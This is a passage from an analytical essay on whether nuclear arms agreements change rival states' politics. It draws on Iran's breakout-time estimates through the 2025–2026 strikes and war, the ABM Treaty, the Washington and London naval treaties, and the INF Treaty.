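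More contact between specialists doesn't guarantee agreement either. At the 1927 naval conference in Geneva, naval delegates bewildered everyone else with formulas for comparing ships that had eight-inch guns with ships that had six-inch guns. The senior British diplomat went home convinced that experts "should be on tap, but not on top". During the early negotiations on a nuclear test ban, seismologists kept trying to reduce an already low error rate in detecting explosions. Critics, many of whom wanted testing to continue, could always reply that some uncertainty remained.

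### Shared ideas and norms

Officials who negotiate for years may also come to think differently about the weapons. No leader has experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations of one come largely from theory. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared ideas about cause and effect, developed the theories behind nuclear arms control. Those ideas then spread to other countries. One such idea was the stability school's view that each side should want the other's missiles to survive an attack. Few generals would reach this view on their own, so a military that acts on it probably learned it from others.

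In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) looked for learning in five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other states, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. He found different degrees of learning in each. He also concluded that learning and "regimes", the rules and expectations that states develop in a particular area, influence each other. An agreement can therefore be both a result and a cause of learning.

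The organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, whom Nye cites, distinguish between correcting one's methods and reconsidering one's aims. A navy that gets better at hiding its submarines has only corrected its methods. The political effect that supporters of an arms agreement hope for is a change of aims, such as when a government stops trying to threaten the other side's submarines because it has come to think that both sides are safer that way.

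Political and institutional changes are hard to observe from outside. Nye notes that the Soviet general Talenskii wrote in 1965 that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that nuclear war could still serve politics. A Soviet lieutenant colonel named Rybkin warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament". Quoting only one of them would give a false picture of what the Soviet military had learned. Spending is better evidence than writing, because a government pays for the forces it builds. But even when one side changes its forces after learning from the other, an agreement may not have caused the change. For example, after watching the Soviets keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons, the US Air Force decided that doing the same might be safe enough.

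Restraint may eventually become a norm, which governments follow because they think breaking it would be wrong or illegitimate. In *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, defined arms control as restraint that states exercise internationally over their armaments policy, including the character, deployment and use of weapons as well as their number. Like Schelling and Halperin, he also thought negotiations could help build a stable military balance, so he doesn't belong wholly to the political side of this dispute. Miller counts Bull's book among the four that still formed the core of the field's thinking in 1984, and observes that this early literature paid very little attention to domestic politics.

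A norm can be detected only in cases where self-interest would predict different behavior. For example, a government might keep to a limit after it has expired or when nobody could punish a breach, or a violator might hide or excuse what it did instead of claiming a right to do it. Nye quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis's suggestion that American caution about using nuclear weapons may owe more to officials' moral sense and concern for public opinion than to fear of escalation. A norm can also be narrower than outsiders would like. Litwak argues that Iran's best position was a nuclear hedge, in which it kept the option of a weapon and avoided the consequences of building one. Iran could have accepted a norm against having the bomb and still wanted a short breakout time.

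### Buying limits or hoping for change

Diplomats call an agreement transactional if it exchanges limits for something the other side wants, even if the two sides remain enemies. A transformational agreement is supposed to change the other government or the relationship. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Crises with North Korea and Iran* (2019) distinguishes between dealing narrowly with a state's nuclear programme and dealing comprehensively with its objectionable behaviour. Litwak's earlier book defines a transformational deal more strictly, as one that affects the character of the regime itself. An agreement could meet the 2019 definition but not the earlier one, for example if Iran stopped arming militias abroad but remained a theocracy.

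Litwak classed the JCPOA as transactional. According to the Wilson Center, the agreement aimed to stop Iran from turning its latent nuclear capability into weapons, and the Obama administration judged that adding regional policy or human rights to the agenda would have ruined the talks. American Foreign Relations reports that arms accords in general have rarely tried to address the political, economic and moral disputes that lead nations to war.

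Yet Litwak thought this limited deal might have large political consequences, because the nuclear question in Iran stood for the larger question of whether the Islamic Republic was, in former president Hashemi Rafsanjani's words, a "revolutionary state" or an "ordinary country". In Litwak's account, Obama defended the deal as a transaction but bet that it would strengthen Iran's moderates, while Khamenei bet that he could take the sanctions relief and block the political change.

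Khamenei's public statements support Litwak's reading of him. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, quotes him saying that for Americans negotiation meant "opening the way for their penetration" in economic, cultural, political and security matters. He said Iran's only purpose in the talks was to get sanctions lifted.

Obama publicly denied making the bet that Litwak attributes to him. He told NPR that the deal was good whether Iran was open to change or "implacably opposed" to the West. He said the United States wanted to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons because it couldn't rely on the regime changing. In *The President's News Conference* (Obama 2015), held the day after the deal, he said he hoped further talks would make Iran less hostile but added, "we're not counting on it."

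Rothkopf (2015), in *President Obama Is Wrong*, called this "intellectually dishonest". He supported the deal, but said that senior officials had long argued that it would ultimately change Iran. His article doesn't quote any of them. The two positions are also compatible if the administration hoped for change but thought the deal worth having without it. Obama had a reason to play down any such hope, because talk of transforming Iran would have strengthened Khamenei's case for resisting. FDD thinks Obama's rhetoric probably strengthened that case anyway. A government's public statements are therefore poor evidence of what it expects an agreement to do.

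The expiry dates are more revealing, because the value of the limits depends heavily on what Iran is like when they end. Obama admitted to NPR that in years 13 to 15 Iran's breakout time might shrink "almost down to zero". He argued that by then the United States would know much more about the programme, and a future president would have the same options as he had. That is a reasonable defence of a transaction, since more than a decade of limits is worth something even if Iran doesn't change. Litwak observes that the nuclear problem was immediate, while nobody could say when Iranian society might change. But Obama himself said that if Iran became like Germany or Sweden, there would be "a different set of conversations" about its nuclear infrastructure. Washington would then worry far less about the same centrifuges, which is Davenport's point about capacity and intent.

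Rothkopf also thought the word "transformational" applied more widely than either Obama or Litwak allowed. Whether or not it changed Iran, the deal was already straining America's relations with Israel and the Gulf states, and it would give European, Chinese and Indian companies a stake in Iran's acceptance. He feared that it would strengthen an unchanged Iran through sanctions relief, which he put at more than 150 billion dollars. Obama answered that Iran had kept funding Hezbollah and Syria's president Bashar al-Assad through years of severe economic trouble. That is evidence that sanctions didn't stop the spending, but Iran might still spend more once it had more money. If an agreement is judged by its political effects, harmful ones like these count against it.

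### Late, tangled and easy to claim

Congress had to take a position on the JCPOA in 2015, years before anyone could know whether trade had changed Iranian politics. A standard that depends on slow social change can't settle a vote like that, but its supporters can make it more useful by saying in advance what they expect to see and when. For example, they could predict that moderates will cut the Revolutionary Guard's budget within three years. That is easier to check than a prediction that Iran will become more moderate, which they could defend after almost any outcome.

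Even if a prediction comes true, the agreement may not have been the cause. Miller gives several cases in which domestic politics determined what agreement was possible. John F. Kennedy wanted a ban on all nuclear tests but settled for a partial one in 1963, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the full ban and he doubted that the Senate would ratify it without their support. Richard Nixon did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, partly because he would have had to concede too much to win military support. Jimmy Carter could not get the SALT II treaty ratified. So when a treaty and friendlier politics appear together, the politics may have come first. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* describes such a case under Mikhail Gorbachev, who held that security between the two powers could only be "mutual". He stopped Soviet underground tests unilaterally from 1985 to 1987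 and let American scientists bring seismic equipment near Soviet nuclear sites.

The order of events and records of internal debates can help separate cause from effect. Historians usually get these records decades later, so the best evidence often arrives too late to affect policy. Capability estimates are available much sooner, though they also involve political guesses.

People also tend to see the political effects that they expected. After the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the American senator Frederick Hale said the British had "hamstrung and hog-tied" the United States. Winston Churchill called the treaty a "hamstringing stipulation" for Britain. In Tokyo, Inukai said the government had betrayed Japan by accepting too little for its defence. The treaty limited the three navies relative to one another, so it is hard to see how all three countries could have lost. Each man could look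 up the permitted tonnage, which suggests that a precise measure doesn't prevent this bias. Political effects lack even that kind of measure. Rothkopf predicted that the officials who had negotiated with Iran would want to present it in a better light afterwards, which is a good reason to have someone else assess the results.

### Treaties without goodwill

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer challenges the assumption that rivals who negotiate are becoming more cooperative. He includes Adler's article among the works that treat arms talks as evidence of cooperation. He argues that states also use arms talks to gain an advantage. His main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences.

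Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a missile defence far better than anything the Soviets could build. They wanted a twelve-site system called Safeguard. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over funding its first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress wouldn't soon pay for the rest. They began to favour strict limits, which would hold the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had approved for the United States. The State Department and the arms control agency also wanted very low limits, but because they thought missile defences were dangerous whichever country had them.

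When Congress later looked willing to fund more sites, the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviets insisted on equality, and the treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one. The equal numbers were not a sign of goodwill from Laird and Packard, whose side also obtained the right to keep testing and a clause that allowed either country to withdraw. Maurer argues that the two camps could compromise because they had different time horizons. Opponents of missile defence got restrictions immediately, while supporters kept the chance to build a system later.

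Given his argument, we can't infer friendly intentions from a signature alone. But an agreement can have political effects that its negotiators didn't intend. In the 1980s advocates of disarmament adopted the ABM Treaty as their own, because they thought limits on defences would make deep cuts in missiles possible. Maurer expects agreements to last longest if they can serve several purposes and adapt as conditions change. The JCPOA was somewhat like this, since Obama and Khamenei could both accept it while expecting opposite things from it.

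The ABM Treaty's end is harder to reconcile with the hope that restraint becomes a norm. By the late 1990s many supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready, and small hostile states with missiles gave them a new reason to want it. In December 2001 the George W. Bush administration announced that the United States would withdraw. Many who had always thought missile defences dangerous saw this as a betrayal, but those who had backed the treaty for competitive reasons had not given up on missile defence after nearly three decades under it.

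## Does a short breakout time predict a bomb?

Iran is a long-running test of the capability position. Since 2013 its estimated breakout time has ranged from a few days to a year, and US intelligence agencies have repeatedly reported whether they thought its leaders had decided to build a bomb. If a short breakout time predicts a bomb, signs of such a decision should have become more common as Iran's breakout time shrank.

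The table's estimates up to 2020 come from the Arms Control Association. Later estimates come from Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) and Responsible Statecraft's *What do we actually know about Iran's nuclear program?* (2026), which cites the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Outside analysts produced the scenarios for the period after the 2025 strikes.

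| Date | Events | Estimated breakout time | US view of a decision to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | Iran enriches uranium to 20% | 2–3 months | Able to build a bomb but had not decided to (2007 estimate, reaffirmed in 2016) |
| 2016 to early 2019 | Iran keeps the JCPOA's limits | About 12 months | No sign that it intended to (2016) |
| June 2020 | Iran exceeds the limits after the US withdrawal | 3–6 months | No decision (2020) |
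| October 2023 | Hamas attacks Israel | Weeks | Not doing the key work for a testable device |
| July 2024 | Iran and Israel have attacked each other directly | 1–2 weeks | Agencies drop that statement but see no decision |
| Early 2025 | Iran and the US begin new talks | Less than a week | Not building a weapon (March 2025) |
| June 2025 | Israel and the US bomb Iran's enrichment plants | Scenarios from weeks to a year | No decision reported before the attack |
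| From 28 February 2026 | Israel and the US go to war with Iran | No reliable figure | New leader more interested in a bomb than his father (July 2026) |

Changes in Iran's uranium stock explain much of the change in its breakout time. Before the interim deal, Iran had about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for one bomb, and it was running more than 10,000 centrifuges. It then diluted or converted the 20 per cent material. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of enriched uranium, but none above 4.5 per cent, so a breakout would still have taken months. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kg at 60 per cent.

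Iran's estimated breakout time fell from twelve months in the JCPOA years to less than a week by early 2025. US agencies reported no decision to build a weapon during that time. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, Iran had been on the threshold of a weapon for more than a year when Israel attacked, and neither Israel, the United States nor the IAEA had presented evidence that Iran had decided to build one.

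The agencies changed their wording once, in July 2024, when they dropped the statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable nuclear device. Iranian scientists had begun computer modelling, metallurgical research and work with conventional explosives, all of which could help to build a bomb. US officials still said this was not a renewed weapons programme. Their judgment about Iran's intentions had become less reassuring because of what they had learned about the scientists' work, not because of a new breakout estimate.

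### A poor forecast or a good warning?

When Davenport argued in 2020 that breakout time doesn't reveal intent, her only evidence was that Iran's breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six. By 2025 the evidence was much stronger, because anyone who had used breakout time to forecast whether Iran would build a bomb would have wrongly predicted one several times.

Few of the measure's careful defenders used it that way, however. The chance that Iran gets a bomb in a given period is roughly:

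chance that its leaders decide to build one × chance that they finish before anyone stops them

Breakout time mainly affects the second factor. Iran never made an open dash for a bomb, so nobody has seen how one would end. The record from 2016 to 2025 provides a good deal of evidence about the first factor, but it can't establish that a breakout time of one week was safe.

Iran's short breakout time left little room for error. With a year's warning, other governments could misjudge Iran's intentions and still have time to correct the mistake, but with only a week they depended on their intelligence being right and up to date. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US analysts expected Iran to need one to two weeks to make the uranium and at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought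 Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. If Mossad was right, other governments had about two weeks to detect a dash, decide on a response and act. Inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily by then, which helped, but they could not see work on the bomb itself at secret sites.

Israel's attack in June 2025 also ended the test early. As far as anyone knew, Iran had not yet decided to build a bomb, but nobody can say what it would have done in 2026 if Israel had not attacked. The threat of force may also have contributed to Iran's restraint. Brewer thinks Iran's leaders doubted they could finish a bomb in time because Israel and the United States had shown that they could detect and disrupt secret work. If so, people who judge by capability can cite the absence of a bomb as evidence for their view, since their inequality was holding. But this explanation still depends on Iran's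 leaders weighing advantages and disadvantages, as Pillar and Davenport expected them to do.

So breakout time was a poor predictor of Iran's decision about building a bomb, though it did give a reasonable indication of how little time other countries would have to respond if that decision changed.

### From asset to liability

A short breakout time is also supposed to help the country that has it, because rivals may hold back for fear that it would rush to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, examined whether this worked for Iran between the Hamas attack of October 2023 and Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. He studied this single case using Iranian actions and statements, press reports, published US assessments and his own conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He admits that open sources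 make it hard to judge how Iran's leaders saw their programme, and that those leaders had no single view.

Brewer says Iran wanted to deter diplomatic pressure over its nuclear programme, heavy retaliation for attacks by its allied militias, and strikes on important targets inside Iran.

He thinks Iran's leaders saw the programme as an asset in the first phase, until about April 2024. The United States declined to censure Iran at the IAEA's board in November 2023 and again in March 2024. Western diplomats said Washington feared that Iran would respond by expanding the programme. Immediately after the November meeting, Iran went back to a faster rate of producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Militias allied with Iran attacked US forces 19 times in ten days before the first American response, and more than 170 times by early February. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's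 atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

The threats became explicit in April. Israel struck Iran's consulate in Syria, killing seven Revolutionary Guard officers, and Iran responded with more than 300 missiles and drones. The Guard officer responsible for defending nuclear sites then warned that an Israeli attack on them would make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel responded by destroying air defence equipment near one of the sites, a smaller attack than it had promised. Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning had deterred a larger one.

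Brewer's second phase begins that summer. Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two thirds of its rockets and missiles. In October it struck Iran's missile factories and destroyed Iran's best air defences. Iran's leaders now depended more on the nuclear programme and were less able to protect it. They also talked about it less. Brewer found that they made very few threats to build a bomb in the weeks when an Israeli attack seemed most likely. During those weeks, the head of the nuclear programme stressed how long it would take Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran pursued talks while quietly continuing its weapons-related research. Around the turn of the year, its scientists reportedly began exploring a faster route to a crude device. Brewer calls this research a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

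By his account, Iran had some temporary success with its first two aims but failed completely with the third. Iran never deterred Israel from punishing it for the militias' attacks. Overall, he writes, "more nuclear capability correlated with less security for Iran."

That sentence describes a correlation over about twenty months in one country, during which much else changed. Brewer's own explanation is that Iran had become weak in conventional arms, while its nuclear programme was advanced enough to worry its enemies and exposed enough to tempt them. Breakout time changed relatively little over the period, from weeks to days. But Iran's allies and air defences collapsed, and a US president who had urged Israel to spare the nuclear sites was succeeded by one who approved an attack. Brewer thinks American opposition was the main reason Israel left the enrichment plants alone in October 2024.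 The short breakout time seems to have given Israel a standing reason to attack, and these other changes seem to have determined when it did.

Part of his chronology doesn't fit his view that Iran's weapons research was a response to its growing weakness. US and Israeli intelligence detected the work around March 2024, when by his account Iran was still confident and Hezbollah was intact. The later setbacks may explain why Iran continued the research and looked for a faster route, but they can't explain why Iran started it.

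The second attack is also evidence against a simple link between breakout time and war. When Israel and the United States struck again on 28 February 2026, US agencies thought Iran was further from a finished weapon than it had been a year earlier. According to Responsible Statecraft, an Israeli defence official told Reuters that the two countries had planned the attack for months and chosen the date weeks in advance. The day before the attack, Omani mediators reported significant progress in nuclear talks. Brewer attributes this larger attack to Iran's military weakness, widespread protests and concern that Iran was rebuilding its forces.

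### Does being close to a bomb usually protect a country?

Long before the attack on Iran, scholars disagreed about the effects of nuclear latency, a state's capacity to build nuclear weapons whether or not it intends to. Brewer reviews both sides. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found in 2015 that latent states are less likely to become targets in international disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argued in 2017 that latency brings greater risks, including preventive pressure and coercion.

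The two positions may both be right. Most governments may be less willing to start a dispute with a latent state, while the few that fear it will build a bomb put much more pressure on it. An average over many countries can also be misleading about Iran. Germany and Japan, for example, are rich and allied to the United States, which could protect them even if their ability to enrich uranium did not. A study has to separate the effect of latency from the effects of advantages like wealth and alliances before anyone can apply its result to a state with powerful enemies and few allies.

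In Tristan Volpe's theory, a state's ability to extract concessions depends on how much latency it has. The state must convince others both that it could build a bomb and that it won't if they meet its demands. A state with very little nuclear technology can't make the threat believable, while one on the verge of a weapon can't make the promise believable. Volpe argues that the best bargaining position is in between, at about the point where a state becomes able to produce bomb material. On that theory, Iran may have had more to bargain with in 2013, when its breakout time was two or three months, than in 2025, when it was days. Iran did obtain sanctions relief after 2013. By 2025 its advanced programme had led Washington to demand stricter limits than Iran's leaders could accept at home, and its secret research made any promise of restraint harder to believe. Volpe mainly explains how states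 extract concessions, though he suggested that the same problem might affect deterrence.

Fuhrmann's later book says that latency should deter an attack when the state can produce bomb material, has a great deal at stake, and has a programme that is not clearly meant for weapons. Brewer argues that Iran met all three conditions and that deterrence failed anyway. He is right about the first two. On the third, US and Israeli intelligence both thought that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not approved a bomb, but Brewer concedes that the remaining ambiguity may have meant little to the people deciding whether to attack. A defender of Fuhrmann could therefore say that Israel no longer saw the third condition as met. Even if Iran met all three, one failure would be compatible with a theory that latency makes attacks less likely.

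If Brewer is right about Iran, limits that lengthen breakout time can also make the state that accepts them safer, by giving its enemies less reason to attack. Iran would gain this in addition to sanctions relief. But Iran would have to trust its enemies not to attack anyway, and in June 2025 Israel struck two days before the next scheduled round of nuclear talks.

### What the bombs did to the estimate

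Israel began by bombing Natanz and Isfahan on 13 June, and it killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during the twelve-day war. The United States joined on 21 June, dropping 12 of its largest conventional bombs on Fordow and also striking Natanz and Isfahan. Together, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

The Arms Control Association took Israel's choice of targets as further evidence that Israel was not responding to an imminent Iranian bomb. Israel did not strike Fordow on the first day, though Iran had produced 166 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent there in the previous quarter and only 19 kg at Natanz. This is weak evidence because the association also says that Israel had no bombs capable of destroying Fordow, which would have been true even if the threat had been imminent.

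American officials soon disagreed about how far the strikes had set Iran back. A preliminary DIA assessment put the setback at months, according to L'Orient Today's *U.S. strikes may have set back Iran nuclear program only months* (2025). The Pentagon later cited one to two years, and the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites. These figures may not measure the same thing. The Arms Control Association pointed out that Iran would not have to rebuild all three sites to get back to the threshold, and that nobody had explained what the setback was measured against.

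Outsiders also lost the means to check. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attack began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's November 2026 report on an Iranian news site, describes what followed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. The following January, the agency warned that without information and access it would be unable to rule out the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use.

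By November 2026 inspectors could not locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent or about 8,600 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA had estimated both amounts before it lost access. By the agency's standards, the 60 per cent material would be enough for about ten bombs. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports. That is much weaker evidence than the regular counts that breakout estimates used to rely on. Tabnak fairly points out that the agency's inability to rule out diversion doesn't prove that any took place.

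The agency has also never seen the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel attacked that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency says it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

After June 2025 nobody outside Iran could verify its uranium stock or its centrifuges, so any breakout estimate relied on assumptions about both. CSIS estimated that Iran might need one to three months to make enough uranium for one bomb if it could still reach its whole stock and had centrifuges in storage. If the 20 and 60 per cent material was destroyed or buried, it might need at least six to twelve months. The Arms Control Association added a worst case in which breakout would take only weeks because Iran had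 already installed advanced centrifuges at a small secret site and moved the 60 per cent uranium there.

In the first CSIS scenario, Iran would spend about six weeks installing centrifuges and only five to ten days enriching uranium for the first bomb. The total time therefore depends mostly on how many centrifuges Iran has hidden and whether any are already running. The IAEA could not properly count Iran's centrifuges after February 2021, when Iran ended its access to the workshops that make them, so the estimates were becoming less certain for years before the bombing.

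Losing the inspectors also affected how quickly other governments could detect a breakout and respond. In early 2025 Iran needed only days to break out, but inspectors would probably have noticed quickly if it had started to enrich to weapons grade at a declared plant. A year later Iran may have needed longer, but other governments would have had to rely on spies and satellites to detect a breakout. They may therefore have had less time to respond, even if breakout time had grown.

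### Nine months to what?

On 4 May 2026, Reuters reported that US agencies still thought Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a nuclear weapon, citing three unnamed sources (published in The Straits Times as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, 2026). This estimate, the best known from 2026, doesn't measure breakout time, because it covers a finished weapon and not just the uranium for one. The comparable estimate before June 2025 was three to six months.

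Almost all of the earlier figure was time to build the bomb, since Iran could have made the uranium in a week or two. The June strikes lengthened the total by about six months. Under the JCPOA, the total was roughly 15 to 18 months, counting the deal's twelve-month breakout time and the three to six months that US agencies assumed in 2025 for building the weapon. The Crisis Group's older estimate for building the weapon would make it longer. By this measure the deal kept Iran further from a bomb than the strikes did, and it kept the inspectors in place. The strikes had the advantage of not requiring Iran's agreement.

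The estimate stayed the same through two months of war in 2026. Reuters' sources said this was partly because the United States had concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry. Analysts also suggested that few important nuclear targets remained that were easy to destroy. Brewer told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

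The estimate may also miss some damage. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, said that killing scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that Iran could no longer protect its sites if it rushed for a weapon. That would make Iran's engineers easier to stop without slowing their work, so it wouldn't show up in an estimate of months.

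The figure measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, so it does not fall just because time passes. It could remain at nine to twelve months in May 2026, almost eleven months after the strikes that lengthened it.

Meanwhile, US assessments of Iran's intentions had become more worrying. An air strike early in the 2026 war killed Ali Khamenei, who had halted the weapons programme in 2003 and issued a religious ruling against the bomb. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. That July, US intelligence agencies judged the son more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Ynet's headline, *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), went further, but other outlets described him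 only as more open or more willing. None of these descriptions means that he is known to have ordered a bomb.

Someone who judged the attacks by capability could point to a gain of about six months, but the political effects arguably included a new leader who wanted the bomb more. Davenport had warned that an attack might have this result. The new leader may have held these views before the war, so the bombing may not have caused them, but the war put him in power.

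### Iran in December 2026

Ten months after the war began, inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In September the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 29 November Eslami said that the agency could not demand access to the damaged sites until it condemned the attacks on them, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran also argued that inspections during a war would help its enemies choose targets. Being attacked during negotiations made that argument easier to defend, whether or not Iran was sincere.

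Talks had stalled over the missing uranium. The Hindustan Times reported that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock and never resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, would discuss the 60 per cent material but not send it abroad. Fighting had resumed 15 days after a memorandum in June, so he asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it within two months. By December, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, Iran was refusing to negotiate on its nuclear programme until the war formally ended.

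Trump was considering further attacks and had suggested that he might wait until the new year. In late November, Yeni Şafak's *Trump administration debates targeting top Iranian leaders to end war* reported that his options included attacking Pickaxe Mountain, a site more than a hundred metres underground. Some analysts think the enrichment plant Iran declared in June 2025 is there, but Grossi has placed it at Isfahan.

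## Do arms agreements change relations between rivals?

The United States and Iran signed two agreements, the JCPOA in 2015 and a memorandum in June 2026, and were still at war after the second. This doesn't prove that the agreements didn't help relations, since the two countries might have fought sooner without them. Likewise, calm after a treaty doesn't prove that the treaty caused it.

### States sign what they already meant to do

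George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments tend to join treaties they already meant to keep. Other scholars had concluded that punishment matters little because states usually comply with treaties. Downs and his colleagues replied that this record might only show that governments avoid demanding treaties. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. If a state plans to build 900 missiles, a treaty with a limit of 1,000 has no depth, because the state can comply without changing its plans. A limit of 500 would make it give up 400 missiles, so it would have a reason to cheat and the other side would need a believable threat of punishment.

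It is hard to tell whether an arms treaty improves relations between rivals, because a government that already wants better relations will often sign one as part of that effort.

South Africa is a clear case of selection. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and only then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in 1991. Anyone who simply compared NPT members with non-members would credit the treaty with a decision that South Africa had already made.

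Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other multilateral treaties to estimate its general willingness to accept treaty commitments and its likelihood of joining the NPT. They then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

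This method works well for states that join almost every treaty or almost none. It works less well for a case like South Africa, because a government's record on trade or human rights treaties doesn't show whether it has just given up a secret weapons programme. The result is still evidence that the NPT did more than record existing intentions, but it doesn't show whether the treaty made rival members, such as Iran and Saudi Arabia, friendlier.

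There are too few major bilateral and regional treaties to match them with similar cases in this way. The remaining evidence is the order of events and the parties' behaviour in matters the treaty didn't cover.

### The Washington ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building large battleships, and the navy was taking about a third of Japan's budget. When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three powers scrap 66 ships, including many still under construction. The treaty of February 1922 fixed their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 and stopped most new construction for ten years. The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made it easier for Japan to accept the smallest share.

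The treaty had real depth because it stopped work on ships already under construction. Relations also improved. Japan gave up its alliance with Britain, which had worried Washington, and withdrew from the Shandong peninsula in China. For most of the decade its foreign ministry favoured cooperation with the Western powers. But all three governments were short of money, and Japan's economy had slumped in 1920, so cutting naval spending already had support before the conference. The conference also produced treaties on China and the Pacific islands, which probably improved relations as much as the battleship ratio did.

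Japan's military plans did not match its diplomacy. In 1923 it revised its defence policy and named the United States as its main hypothetical enemy. Many Japanese naval officers thought they needed 70 per cent of American strength to be safe in their own waters, and they never accepted the treaty's 60 per cent. Admiral Katō Kanji, who had argued for 70 per cent in Washington, became a leader of the "fleet faction", which fought the navy's "treaty faction" for the next decade.

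The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers and made the quarrel much worse. Prime Minister Hamaguchi pushed it through, and a nationalist shot him that November. Inukai, who had accused Hamaguchi's government of betraying Japan's defence, later became prime minister, and naval officers murdered him in 1932. Over the next two years the navy minister forced out leading members of the treaty faction. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

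The naval treaties therefore helped Japan's moderates while money was short, but also gave their opponents an easily understood grievance, the 5:5:3 ratio. The treaties weren't the main reason Japan turned to war, however. The US Congress barred Japanese immigrants in 1924, the Depression ruined Japan's export trade, and the army, which the naval treaties didn't limit, seized Manchuria in 1931.

### The INF Treaty and the end of the Cold War

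The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 accompanied a much larger change in relations, but the political change began before the treaty. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and wanted to spend less on the military. The missile talks had stalled because Moscow insisted that any deal also limit American missile defence. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987, and ten months later he and Ronald Reagan agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

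The parties soon changed their behaviour in other areas too. In May 1988 Reagan said in Moscow that he no longer considered the Soviet Union an "evil empire". That December Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and Soviet forces left Afghanistan two months later. But Gorbachev had called Afghanistan a "bleeding wound" in February 1986, and by the end of that year, before the treaty was signed, his colleagues had agreed to withdraw. The treaty probably contributed to a change already under way. It may have helped Gorbachev by showing his critics at home that Washington would make a bargain, and by showing Americans that Moscow would accept intrusive inspections.

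Some American officials saw no change in Soviet aims even then. Robert Joseph, who attended the 1987 summit, recalls in *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (Trachtenberg, 2026) that the Soviets asked to cut a few inches off some missile launch vehicles and use them on farms instead of destroying them. The chief American negotiator agreed, and Joseph says the Soviets later gave the vehicles to a nuclear-armed ally. He doesn't name the ally or give a date.

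The treaty couldn't prevent relations from getting worse again. The United States formally accused Russia of violating it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019.

### Conventional forces in Europe

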